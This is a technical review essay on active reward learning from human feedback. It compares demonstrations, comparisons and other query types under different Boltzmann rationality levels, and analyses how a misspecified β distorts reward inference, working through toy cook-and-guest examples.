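In 2020, Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner free to choose would arrive at the same order. They built eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 cells, where a cell's reward depends on the red, green and blue values of its colour. They used four for learning and four for measuring regret. Each world had ten pairs of start and goal positions for which the learner could request feedback. One learner could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third could choose between them. Each learner had ten rounds, and the results are averages over 50 true reward functions.

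Demonstrations ruled out many candidates in the first rounds and then hardly any. Comparisons ruled them out more slowly but continued to do so in later rounds. The learner with both types requested demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with lower regret than the learner with only demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer rounds than the learner with only comparisons.

The experiment's design probably explains the levelling-off. The four learning worlds offer 40 pairs of start and goal, and an error-free demonstration shows only the best path for its pair. If two candidate reward functions have the same best path for all 40 pairs, such demonstrations can't tell them apart. A comparison can still do so because it may involve two paths that are both worse than the best one.

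Two features of the experiment favour demonstrations. The more important is that the learner treated every answer as an error-free constraint (infinite β), so the experiment could not show any effect of noise on the choice.

The other is the score. The paper proposes information gain, but the experiment used the number of candidates that would remain after the answer, taking the average for a demonstration and the worst case for a comparison. Suppose a comparison would leave either 60 or 40 of 100 equally likely candidates. It would leave 52 on average, but its score is 60, so a demonstration that leaves 55 on average would score better.

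### The order of data already planned

A theorem by Bıyık and colleagues seems to support the same rule. Their method, DemPref (2020), starts from a few demonstrations and then actively chooses comparisons. Theorem 2 states that this order yields at least as much information about the reward function as collecting the same demonstrations after the comparisons.

The proof rests on the difference between passive and active data. The learner in DemPref has no say in what the person demonstrates, so the demonstrations D are the same whenever they arrive. It does choose the comparisons, and it chooses better if it has already seen D. Write I for information about the reward function θ. Then

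I(θ; D) + I(θ; answers to questions chosen after D | D) ≥ I(θ; D) + I(θ; answers to questions chosen before D | D)

The left side is the total when demonstrations come first. The right side is the total when comparisons come first, since the order in which the learner reads a fixed set of answers doesn't change the total.

The inequality holds for a single comparison, because the question chosen after D is by definition the best one given D. It is less certain for several comparisons, because DemPref chooses questions greedily, and the proof does not rule out that the questions chosen without D happen to form a better set.

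Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only the order in which to collect data that the designer has already decided to collect. Both sides of its inequality contain the same demonstrations and the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't show that a demonstration is worth more than a comparison, or that the learner should request one at all. If the demonstrations come from a person with β = 0, who acts at random, they carry no information, and the theorem still holds because the two sides are equal. The theorem also leaves open what happens if the learner can choose the starting state of a demonstration, because the demonstration is then an active query too and would benefit from earlier comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues concede that with several active sources, the best order may depend on how informative and how costly each one is.

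Their simulations tested how much the order matters. In four tasks, each repeated 100 times, a simulated person gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than putting it later. Leaving it out did much more harm, especially in the first few questions.

In a separate set of simulations, the learner was given one demonstration and 10 comparisons. Without a demonstration, reaching the same accuracy took 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. These figures probably overstate the value of demonstrations, since the learner chose its comparisons by volume removal, which tends to select poor questions. In the arm task, the learner learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good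 demonstrations with the arm, which meant that the extra ones drew the learner towards the wrong reward functions.

In one study, fifteen participants trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers because both ways worked about equally well with a simulated user. The participants, however, judged that the robot did the task better after the training with comparisons, and many complained that the arm was hard to steer. Another cause was that the learner with five demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so the arm never went near the goal. The number of comparisons needed to replace a demonstration may therefore differ between a simulated user and a person who struggles with the controls.

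### The crossover

Ghosal and colleagues examined how noise affects the choice. In their coloured grid, they gave the simulated person the same β for every feedback type, found the most informative query of each type, and repeated this for a range of β values. The best demonstration was more informative than the best comparison at high β, but less informative at low β.

They call it surprising that a demonstration is not more informative than a comparison at every β, since a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. The same β implies many more mistakes in a larger choice set, which makes the result less surprising.

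The exact point where the curves cross is uncertain because the learner scores demonstrations by sampling and the printed formula for demonstrations lacks a factor of 1/β. Sampling tends to inflate the best demonstration's score, so it cannot explain why demonstrations score lower than comparisons at low β, but it may exaggerate their advantage at high β.

The paper's appendix contains a toy model that avoids both problems. It has no sequences of actions, so it needs no Q-values, and it is small enough to solve exactly.

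### A guest and a menu

The toy model has N "directions", each with two sides, plus and minus. The person cares about exactly one direction and wants one of its sides, which makes 2N candidate reward functions, all equally likely at first. Each direction comes with two extreme options, one per side, and 2K conservative options, K per side. The rewards are as follows, with R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0:

| | Right direction, right side | Right direction, wrong side | Another direction |
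| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme option | R₁ | −R₁ | R₃ |
| Conservative option | R₂ | −R₂ | R₃ |

For example, suppose a cook is trying to learn a guest's taste. The guest cares about either spice or sweetness, and wants either a lot of it or none, so N = 2 and there are four candidate tastes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Ten dishes on the menu differ in spice: one very hot, one completely bland, four fairly hot and four fairly bland (K = 4). Another ten differ in sweetness in the same way. If R₁ = 2, R₂ = 1 and R₃ = 0.5, a guest who wants hot food gets a reward of 2 from the very hot dish, 1 from a fairly hot one, −1 from a fairly bland one, −2 from the completely bland one, and 0.5 from any of the sweetness dishes.

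In a comparison, the cook offers the guest two dishes, here the very hot one and the completely bland one, with β = 0.25. For a guest who cares about spice, the dishes differ in value by 4, so β times the gap is 1. This guest picks the dish they prefer 73.1% of the time, and the answer gives 0.16 bits, as in the earlier example with two trajectories. But half the guests care about sweetness. To them both dishes are worth 0.5, so they pick at random and the cook learns nothing. The expected gain is therefore half of 0.16, or 0.080 bits.

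A demonstration means that the guest orders from the whole menu. This is how often a guest who wants hot food orders each kind of dish:

| | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The very hot dish | 7.5% | 20.3% | 48.8% |
| A fairly hot dish | 23.5% | 29.9% | 26.4% |
| A bland dish | 17.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| A dish that differs in sweetness | 51.9% | 45.3% | 24.3% |

At β = 2, nearly half of these guests order the very hot dish, and that order raises the cook's probability that the guest wants hot food from 25% to 91%. An order for a fairly hot dish raises it only to 57%. At β = 0.25, more than half of the orders are from the other half of the menu, and even an order for the very hot dish raises the probability only to 36%.

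The general formula gives the expected information gain, in bits, from these probabilities. The table also has a column for another comparison, the very hot dish against the very sweet one.

| | Very hot or completely bland? | Very hot or very sweet? | Order from the menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.25 | 0.080 bits | 0.046 bits | 0.034 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.435 bits | 0.464 bits | 0.375 bits |
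| β = 2 | 0.498 bits | 0.833 bits | 1.030 bits |

At β = 0.25, the comparison of hot and bland is worth more than twice as much as an order, but at β = 2 it is worth less than half as much. Even when a guest has the same β for both types of feedback, its value determines whether the guest teaches better through comparisons or demonstrations.

### Two opposing effects

Comparisons benefit from leaving out uninformative options. When the cook offers only the very hot and the completely bland dish, the guest cannot order a mild one, which would reveal little. This matters most at low β, when most orders are for mild dishes simply because there are so many. Removing the 16 mild dishes from the menu raises the gain from an order at β = 1 from 0.375 to 0.718 bits, more than either comparison yields.

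A comparison, however, may be about the wrong attribute. The cook has to decide what to offer before knowing whether the guest cares about spice or sweetness, and half the time the cook learns nothing from asking about spice. However reliable the guest is, the question cannot yield more than 0.5 bits. An order from the menu shows which attribute the guest cares about without the cook having to ask. This is a great advantage at high β, and an order from a guest who never errs yields the full 2 bits.

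As β approaches zero, the gains from the comparison and the demonstration both shrink in proportion to β², so their ratio stays fixed, at about 2.3 to 1 in favor of the comparison in this example. The cook learns almost nothing from a very noisy guest either way, but even less from the guest's orders than from comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues consider only comparisons between the two extremes of a single direction, such as hot against bland. They argue that this is hardly a limitation, since the best comparison can only be better than these. That is enough to show that comparisons are better than demonstrations at low β, but not that demonstrations are better at high β, because they would have to be better than the best comparison.

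With two directions, there is a better comparison, between the very hot dish and the very sweet one. Guests who want hot food or dislike sweetness tend to pick the hot dish, and the others tend to pick the sweet one. No guest is indifferent, so the question can yield up to 1 bit. At β = 0.25 it yields less information than the comparison between hot and bland because the gaps in reward are smaller, but at β = 1 it yields more. Including it moves the crossover between comparison and demonstration from a β of about 1.14 to about 1.5.

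The finding therefore still holds, although comparisons are more informative over a wider range than in the paper's calculation. At the high end, demonstrations remain more informative because a comparison can give at most 1 bit, while a reliable guest's order approaches 2 bits. With more than two directions, a comparison across directions can also miss the one that matters, though less often than a comparison within one direction.

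The toy model also shows that the old rule, "demonstrations first, comparisons later", is right for reliable people who have not yet revealed what they care about. Once the cook knows that the guest cares about spice, but not whether the guest wants it hot or bland, a comparison of hot and bland at β = 2 is worth 0.996 bits and an order only 0.720. Ghosal and colleagues note that, more generally, comparisons beat demonstrations at every β when there is a single direction and at least some conservative options. The cook should therefore start by asking a reliable guest to order from the menu, and switch to comparisons after learning what the guest cares about. For a guest with β = 0.25, comparisons are better from the start.

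### Counting the person's time

A demonstration usually takes more effort than a comparison. Ghosal and colleagues leave this out and list it among the limitations of their study. Suppose, for illustration, that a demonstration takes 60 seconds and a comparison 10. At β = 2, where the demonstration has the higher gain, the rates are:

| | Gain | Time | Gain per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order from the menu | 1.030 bits | 60 s | 0.017 bits |
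| Very hot or completely bland? | 0.498 bits | 10 s | 0.050 bits |
| Very hot or very sweet? | 0.833 bits | 10 s | 0.083 bits |

Both comparisons yield more information per second than the demonstration, by factors of about 3 and 5. Even an error-free demonstration would yield only 2 bits in a minute, or 0.033 bits per second. To match the better comparison at β = 2, the demonstration would have to take about 12 seconds.

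Rates can be misleading, because the gains from successive questions don't always add up. Six comparisons at 0.833 bits each would total 5 bits, but there are only 2 bits to learn. Here, though, two comparisons give more information than the demonstration in a third of the time. If the cook first offers the very hot dish and the very sweet one, then the very hot dish and the one with no sweetness, the two answers together give 1.67 bits, while the demonstration gives 1.03.

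The alternative is to subtract a penalty for the person's time, set in bits per second, from the gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do in the rule that also determines when their learner stops. At a penalty of 0.01 bits per second, the demonstration is worth 1.03 − 0.60 = 0.43 and the better comparison 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73. At a tenth of that penalty, the demonstration wins by 0.97 to 0.82. The two rules choose differently whenever the penalty is below about 0.004 bits per second. In this example the subtraction rule then makes the worse choice, because it scores only the next question and two quick comparisons would beat the demonstration.

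The time a person spends waiting also counts. The 2020 system needed 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so a comparison that takes 10 seconds to answer uses 55 seconds of the person's time. The better comparison then yields 0.015 bits per second, slightly less than the demonstration.

### Four types of feedback

In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), the robot chooses among four types of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and binary answers. For a correction, the robot shows a trajectory and the person improves it. For a binary answer, the person only accepts or rejects the trajectory.

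INQUIRE finds the query with the highest expected information gain within each type of feedback and then requests the best type overall. To limit computation, it draws a set of random trajectories from the robot's current state and computes exp(β × reward) for each trajectory under each sampled reward function. All four likelihoods are combinations of these values, so the learner computes the values only once per round.

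Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems: estimating a list of eight numbers, controlling a linear system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In the number problem, where demonstrations were not available, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and comparisons after that. In the other three, it requested one demonstration and then comparisons, except for an occasional demonstration in the landing task.

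This result agrees with the old rule, but the setting made it likely. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the learner used β = 20 for all four types of feedback. In the toy model, a demonstration is also the better first request when the teacher is reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people make mistakes, and that these differ by feedback type, so they suggest a separate β for each type.

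INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref, which always began with three demonstrations, and better than learners restricted to one type of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 queries from the same state. Further demonstrations from one state are nearly identical, so a learner that keeps requesting them gains little information. Some of the lead over DemPref may instead come from how the comparisons were chosen. DemPref used volume removal, while INQUIRE used information gain, a better criterion that would have given it an advantage even with the same sequence of feedback types.

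The researchers then assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a binary answer. With these costs, INQUIRE mixed the types more. It asked many more binary questions, at the start in the linear system, in the middle in the number problem, and throughout in the landing task. On average, it learned more than the other methods for a given total cost.

INQUIRE's formula is odd, however, because it divides the gain by the logarithm of the cost rather than by the cost itself. A demonstration, at twice the cost of a comparison, then needs only 1.3 times the gain to be chosen, rather than twice. The choice also depends on the unit of cost. If all four costs were divided by five, to become 4, 3, 2 and 1, the logarithm for a binary answer would be zero and its score infinite. The researchers chose the costs as an example and did not measure how hard people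 find each type of feedback, so the results show that cost can change the choice, but not which choice would be right for a real person.

### Feedback for a series of tasks

All these methods value an answer by what it reveals about one reward function. A robot that works beside a person all day must also consider whether it will ever use the answer. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot with a list of objects to sort. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to demonstrate a new skill, ask for the person's preference, or leave the object to the person. To answer a preference request, the person picks a favourite from all the options, such as the right bin for a mug, rather than comparing two trajectories.

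Their planner, COIL, treats this as a facility location problem, a standard problem in operations research. A company has to decide which warehouses to open so that the cost of opening them plus the cost of serving every customer is as low as possible:

minimise Σ fᵢ + Σ min cᵢⱼ, with the first sum over the opened warehouses i, the second over all customers j, and each minimum over the opened warehouses

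COIL treats planning as a problem of choosing which warehouses to open, with tasks as the customers. Teaching a skill is like opening a warehouse that has a high one-time cost but can then serve every similar later task. Asking the person to do a task is like opening a warehouse that serves only that task. Exact solutions take too long for large problems, so COIL uses an approximation whose running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of tasks. To decide whether to request a preference, COIL makes a new plan for each possible answer and averages the costs of these plans, weighted by how likely each answer is. It makes the request if this average plus the cost of asking is no higher than the cost of the current plan.

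In the simulations, each task cost 10 if the robot did it and 80 if the person did it. A preference request cost 20, and teaching a skill cost 50, 100 or 200. If an object of the same kind appears m times, leaving it to the person costs 80m. Teaching the skill, asking for the preference once and having the robot handle all m objects costs 70 + 10m, 120 + 10m or 220 + 10m, depending on the cost of teaching. When teaching costs 50, the two options are equal for a single object, and teaching costs less for two or more. When teaching costs 100, it is the lower-cost option if there are at least two objects, and when it costs 200, if there are at least four.

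In a gridworld with 15 objects of up to nine kinds, Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a learner that used information gain. They averaged the results over 30 sequences of tasks.

| Cost of teaching a skill | Total cost, COIL | Total cost, information gain | Preference requests, COIL | Preference requests, information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 840 | 974 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
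| 200 | 1,158 | 1,310 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

At a teaching cost of 50, the methods tie, as the calculation predicts. At 100 and 200, COIL lowers the total cost by about 14% and 12%. It leaves rare objects to the person and doesn't ask about preferences it will never need, whereas the other learner asks about every kind of object. A stronger baseline, which plans its lessons but asks for a preference whenever it is unsure, comes much closer to COIL, with total costs of 893 and 1,200. At the highest teaching cost, the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

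COIL also tracks whether lessons succeed. In a simulated packing task with 30 objects, the mugs were too wide for the robot's gripper, so no demonstration could teach the skill. After a failed lesson, COIL lowered its estimate that the next one would work and began to leave the mugs to the person. With the cost of a lesson set at 100, this reduced the total cost from 1,940 to 1,722. The information-gain learner requested a lesson for each of the 30 objects, and its total cost was 3,839. This is surprising because such a learner should expect little from a repeated lesson, so the size of the gap may be partly due to how the researchers adapted information gain to their setting.

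Vats and colleagues also ran the planner on a real conveyor belt with five sequences of 20 objects. In the four runs without a teaching failure, COIL's average cost was 870, compared with 1,075 for the stronger baseline, and it requested 1.5 preferences per run instead of 14. COIL must be given the sequence of objects in advance, and the person's preferences must not change during the run. It also needs a good estimate of how well a skill learned on one object carries over to the next.

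## How a wrong rationality level distorts what is learned from an answer

So far the learner has known the person's true β. In practice it has to assume a value, which affects both the questions it asks and what it infers from the answers. The effect on inference is easier to study with the question and answer fixed.

In the example of the cook and the guest, if a guest with β = 0.25 orders the very hot dish, the probability that this guest wants hot food is 36%. A cook who assumes β = 2 calculates 91%, because under that assumption the order makes a taste for hot food 20 times as likely as a taste for sweet food, while at the guest's actual β it is 1.5 times as likely.

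About a fifth of the time, this guest first orders one of the four extreme dishes. The cook is then 91% sure that the guest has the matching taste, but is right only 36% of the time.

In the reverse case, a guest with β = 2 orders the very hot dish and the cook assumes β = 0.25. The cook gives hot food a probability of 36% instead of the correct 91%, and would need eight such orders to reach 91%.

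If the cook had to choose a dish after the first order, he would still serve the very hot one in all these cases, because a taste for hot food is always the most probable. A wrong β changes his confidence after this single order, but not his choice. It can change behaviour only if the learner also has conflicting evidence, or an alternative whose appeal depends on how sure the learner is.

### Five answers in the coloured grid

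In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues measured how the assumed β affected the learner's behaviour in their coloured grid. They simulated people with a range of true β values and tested demonstrations, comparisons and stops separately. Each learner received five answers to randomly chosen queries and then optimised its average reward function. One learner used the default β of 1, another used the true β, and a third used a β fitted to earlier answers about known reward functions. They averaged the results over ten reward functions, with two random seeds.

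When the true β was far below 1, the default learner had much higher regret than the other two, which performed almost identically. When the true β was above 1, so that the default underestimated it, all three had about the same regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side, and they warn in their abstract that overestimating it can have "dire effects".

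However, the default β was always 1, so the learner could only overestimate the rationality of noisy people and underestimate that of reliable ones. Five answers from a reliable person contain few mistakes, so they are easier to learn from even with the wrong β. The experiment shows that underestimating a reliable person's rationality does little harm, but it doesn't test a case where the true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.05.

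A smaller experiment in the appendix varies the assumed β for the same simulated people, who plan short-sightedly. Lowering it from the default of 1 to 0.5 brought the learner closer to the one with the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made the learner worse. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller overestimate of β, so this experiment doesn't test a real underestimate either.

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues found something similar for a related coefficient, which describes how reliably a person chooses the more informative type of feedback. They simulated people with different true values of this coefficient, let the learner assume values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. Regret was high when the learner treated the person's choice of feedback type as informative but it was not.

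### Why the reward values suffer more than behaviour

Underestimating β did raise the squared error between the learned and true values of the four colours in the coloured grid, although regret stayed low. One explanation is that a low assumed β shrinks the learned values towards zero. This is simpler than the explanation from Ghosal and colleagues, who point out that adding a constant to a reward function can change all its values without changing behaviour.

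For comparisons, the shrinkage can be calculated. Let d be the difference in tile counts between the preferred and the rejected trajectory, one number for each colour. If the candidates are spread evenly over the unit sphere and the assumed β is small, the posterior average is

average reward function ≈ (β/8) × (sum of d over all comparisons)

After a single comparison, the length of this average grows from 0 to about 0.42 as β increases, but its direction is the same for every positive β. The best behaviour depends only on the direction, unless there is also a reward of fixed size, such as a bonus for reaching the goal.

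The squared error does depend on length. The true reward function has length 1, so a learner whose average reward estimate is close to zero has a squared error of about 1. A learner that is certain of an unrelated reward function has an error of 2, and one that is certain of the exact opposite has an error of 4. Strongly underestimating rationality therefore leaves the learner with roughly the error it had before any feedback, whereas overestimating it can increase the error.

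At β = 0 the average is zero, so the learner has no basis for choosing one behaviour over another. Underestimating β is harmless for regret only if the assumed value is above zero and the answers, added up in this way, point in a good direction.

### When one mistake outweighs four correct answers

A wrong β can reverse the learner's conclusion when the answers conflict. Suppose two reward functions, X and Y, are equally likely. In four comparisons, the person prefers a trajectory that is better by 2 under X and by 0.5 under Y. In a fifth, the preferred trajectory is worse by 1 under X and better by 1 under Y.

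| Assumed β | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 1% | 99% |

Suppose X is true and the person has β = 0.5. The fifth answer is then a mistake, which this person makes 38% of the time when the gap is 1. A learner that assumes the true β gives X a probability of 63%. With a tenth of the true β, it still puts X slightly ahead, but with ten times the true β, it gives Y almost all the probability.

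At an assumed β of 5, the four correct answers are only weak evidence for X, because a person that reliable would probably give each one under either reward function (99.995% of the time under X and 92% under Y). It would take 64 such answers to cancel the one mistake, compared with two at β = 0.5.

The third proposition of Ghosal and colleagues covers cases like this. Suppose the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ under the true reward function r*. Then

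P(answer | r*, β) ≤ exp(−β · Δ)

The true reward function can keep its posterior probability if the answer is an equally bad mistake under every other candidate. But it can lose most of its probability to a candidate under which the chosen option is the best. Such a candidate gives the answer a probability of at least 1/n, where n is the number of options. If the two start out equally likely, the odds of the true reward function against that candidate are therefore at most n · exp(−β · Δ) after the answer. With two options, Δ = 1 and an assumed β of 10, the odds are at most about 1 to 11,000.

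The proof shows only that the likelihood of the true reward function stays below an upper bound that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. This is weaker than the proposition's claim that the likelihood itself falls exponentially. For example, suppose a person has 100 options, of which the best is worth 1, the next 0.9 and the other 98 nothing, and picks the one worth 0.9. The likelihood of this answer is 1% at β = 0, rises to 31% at a β of about 6.8, and falls to 0.7% at β = 50.

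Demonstrations are often good but not perfect. A learner that assumes a high β treats a small flaw in a demonstration as strong evidence against the true reward function. If it assumes a very low β, it treats the demonstration as barely more likely than a random choice and so discards most of the information in it.

### When the person makes no mistakes

If the person instead holds Y and has β = 5, all five answers in the table are correct, and the learner should give Y 99%. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 gives Y only 37% and favours X. Underestimating β can therefore also lead the learner to favour the wrong reward function.

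The first proposition of Ghosal and colleagues seems to rule this out, at least for a person who never errs, but its proof is flawed. The proposition is that such a person's true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β, so no other candidate makes the answers more probable. The proof starts from the fact that the person picks the option with the highest true reward, and infers that no other candidate gives this option a higher value. That doesn't follow, and the proof also leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.

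A choice between two tiles shows that the true reward function can fail to be the maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose a red tile is worth 0.8 and a blue one 0.6, and the person picks red. Another candidate reward function gives red 1 and blue 0. Both satisfy the requirement that the squared values add up to 1. At an assumed β of 1, the person's answer has a probability of 55% under the true reward function, where the tiles differ by 0.2, and 73% under the other, where they differ by 1.

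Asking the same question again makes this worse. After ten answers in favour of red, the learner calculates that the other candidate is 17 times as likely as the true one. If the learner assumes that the person is noisy, a large gap in reward best explains why every answer favoured red. If it assumed an infinite β, the two candidates would stay equally likely, since an error-free person would pick red under either.

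The proposition does hold if two further conditions are met:

1. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is the same for every candidate.
2. No candidate gives the chosen option a higher value than the true reward function does.

The toy model meets both conditions. Under every taste, the dishes have the same set of values in a different order, and the value of the very hot dish is never above 2. In the coloured grid, different reward functions usually produce different denominators, even though the reward functions all have length 1.

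### Confidence does not always rise with β

According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the posterior and argue from the two extreme values of β. At β = 0 the learner keeps its prior, and at infinite β every answer becomes a hard constraint.

This argument doesn't establish what happens in between, and the posterior need not narrow at all if the answer rules out no reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely at first, and the chosen option is better than the only alternative by 1 under one of them and by 10 under the other.

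| Assumed β | Probability of the reward function with the gap of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 50% |

The learner's confidence peaks when it assumes a β of about 0.3, then falls back to its starting value as the assumed β rises. At a very high β, the learner expects a correct answer whether the gap is 1 or 10, so the answer provides no evidence about the size of the gap. If the person's β is 0.3, the learner should be 62% confident, and a learner that assumes β = 10 is less confident than that.

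The proposition does hold in some simple cases. If two equally likely candidates favor different options by the same margin g, an answer changes the log-odds between them by β · g, so confidence after one answer rises steadily with β. Even after several answers with different margins, β doesn't affect which candidate leads, because it multiplies the whole sum of log-odds changes. In the example with X and Y, β could reverse the conclusion only because the margins under the two reward functions were different.

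### What more answers can repair

With enough data, a wrong β may do no harm. Suppose the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. For a Boltzmann-rational person,

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

A learner that assumes twice the true β will infer gaps in Q that are half their true size, so the learned reward function has half the true scale but still leads to the same behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the general result that any finite, positive β can replace any other without changing how the learned reward function ranks policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to people whose β varies with their reward function.

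Errors in other parameters can do more harm. Skalse and Abate measure error with a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero if two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Even a slight mistake in the learner's assumed discount factor or transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

Their result for β requires both complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and a reward function that can take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale, and a wrong β can then cause a lasting error. Return to the two tiles, with red at 0.8 and blue at 0.6, and suppose the learner knows that both values are positive. A person with β = 2 picks red 59.9% of the time. With unlimited answers to this one question, the learner infers:

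| Assumed β | Gap that fits the answers best | Inferred value of red | Inferred value of blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 (the largest possible is 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Underestimating β does more damage here than overestimating it. The learner that assumes β = 0.2 rates blue tiles as worthless, while the one that assumes β = 20 rates both colours almost correctly. Asking about each colour separately would reduce the error, because the answers would show how much each is worth compared with nothing. But plenty of data does not by itself make an underestimate safe.

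### Slow learning or false certainty

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) describe the same trade-off for investors in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer how a person judges financial risk from choices between two portfolios. Each candidate for the person's way of judging risk is a formula that turns a portfolio's possible losses into a single risk score. An answer has a likelihood of 1/(1 + exp(−κ)) under a candidate it agrees with and 1/(1 + exp(κ)) under one it disagrees with. The learning rate κ therefore acts as an assumed β, except that the likelihood doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the portfolios' risk scores.

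A single answer shifts the log-odds between two candidates by at most κ. Liu and colleagues warn that too large a κ makes the learner overconfident and too small a κ makes it learn slowly. When the person's reliability is unknown, they propose the cautious value

κ = log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the lowest probability with which the person is thought to pick the preferred portfolio. For p = 0.55, this gives a κ of about 0.2.

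In this method, the posterior provably converges to the right candidate for any positive value of the assumed rationality level κ, if that candidate is on the list and the person does better than chance by at least a fixed margin. κ can't change the ranking of the candidates, because they all start out equally likely and are ranked by how many answers they agree with. It changes only how probable each candidate is, which matters if the learner stops asking once one candidate is probable enough.

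Suppose the learner has two candidates that disagree on every question, and stops when one reaches 99% probability. With κ = 0.2 (rounded), it needs 23 more answers for one candidate than for the other. With κ = 2.2, which is right for a person who picks the preferred portfolio 90% of the time, it needs only three more.

| | Learner assumes 55% | Learner assumes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person is right 55% of the time | 225 questions on average, wrong candidate in 1% of cases | 9 questions, wrong in 35% |
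| Person is right 90% of the time | 29 questions, almost never wrong | 4 questions, wrong in 0.1% |

Overestimating the person's reliability leads the learner to stop with the wrong candidate about a third of the time, while underestimating it adds about 25 questions. The case for assuming a low rationality level is strongest here, because more questions are available and asking them is a small burden compared with a wrong result.

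Liu and colleagues used κ = 0.2 in all their experiments. Their learner usually found the right candidate within about 100 questions, even when the simulated person picked the preferred option only 60% of the time. These results show that this cautious setting works in their task, but the experiments did not compare it with other values, so the warning about larger and smaller values rests only on their argument.

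### When to assume more noise

For interpreting answers, "when unsure, assume more noise" is a reasonable rule if the learner has only a few answers, some of them may be wrong, and a confident mistake would do serious harm. The rule is not guaranteed to help, and the simulations in the coloured grid support underestimating rationality modestly, not setting it close to zero.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives some further theoretical support. It shows that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward values is at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, where c depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The KL divergence measures how much worse the learner predicts the person's answers than it would with the right model.

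This divergence can be much larger when the learner overestimates β than when it underestimates it. For two options with a gap of 1, the divergence is 5.9 bits if the learner assumes β = 10 for a person with β = 0.1, and 0.93 bits if those values are swapped. An overestimate can produce an arbitrarily large divergence, but an underestimate can't produce more than 1 bit per comparison, because even a learner that expects random answers gives each option a probability of 50%.

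However, the bound's constant c gets smaller as the assumed β approaches zero, which weakens the guarantee for very low values. Hong and colleagues also construct tiny model errors that make the inferred reward badly wrong, but these require a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

Whether caution helps also depends on the learner's alternatives to acting on its best guess. Suppose the cook can serve the very hot dish or a safe meal that every guest values at 1. After one order for the very hot dish, serving it again has an expected value of 0.71 if the guest is noisy (β = 0.25) and 1.86 if the guest is reliable (β = 2). A cook who overestimates the noisy guest's β and so serves the hot dish loses 0.29 on average compared with the safe meal, while a cook who underestimates the reliable guest's β and so serves the safe meal loses 0.86 on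 average compared with the hot dish.

If serving the hot dish to someone who wants bland food carried a penalty of 20 instead of 2, and guests ordered just as before, overestimating the noisy guest's rationality would become the worse error. It would lose 2.70 on average, while underestimating the reliable guest's rationality would still lose 0.86.

Another way to be cautious, besides lowering β, is to use generalised Bayesian inference, in which a learning rate ω controls how strongly the data count. Statisticians use it when they don't fully trust the likelihood. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) calibrates ω so that the posterior's spread matches an estimate of how much the posterior mean would vary from one sample to another.

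For answers to a query, this means raising the likelihood to the power ω. A power below 1 reduces confidence without changing which candidate fits best, whereas a lower β can change both. In the example with X and Y, a learner that assumes β = 5 gives Y a probability of 99%, but with ω = 0.1 it would give Y 62%. Y would still be the wrong favourite if the fifth answer was a mistake, but later answers could correct the error much more easily.

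## How a wrong rationality level changes which question is asked

An active learner uses β twice in each round. It first uses β to predict how the person would answer each available query, and scores the queries from those predictions. After the person answers, it uses β again to update the probabilities of the candidate reward functions. A wrong β can therefore make the learner ask the wrong question, as well as distort the update, which was the only possible effect in the previous section, where the question was fixed.

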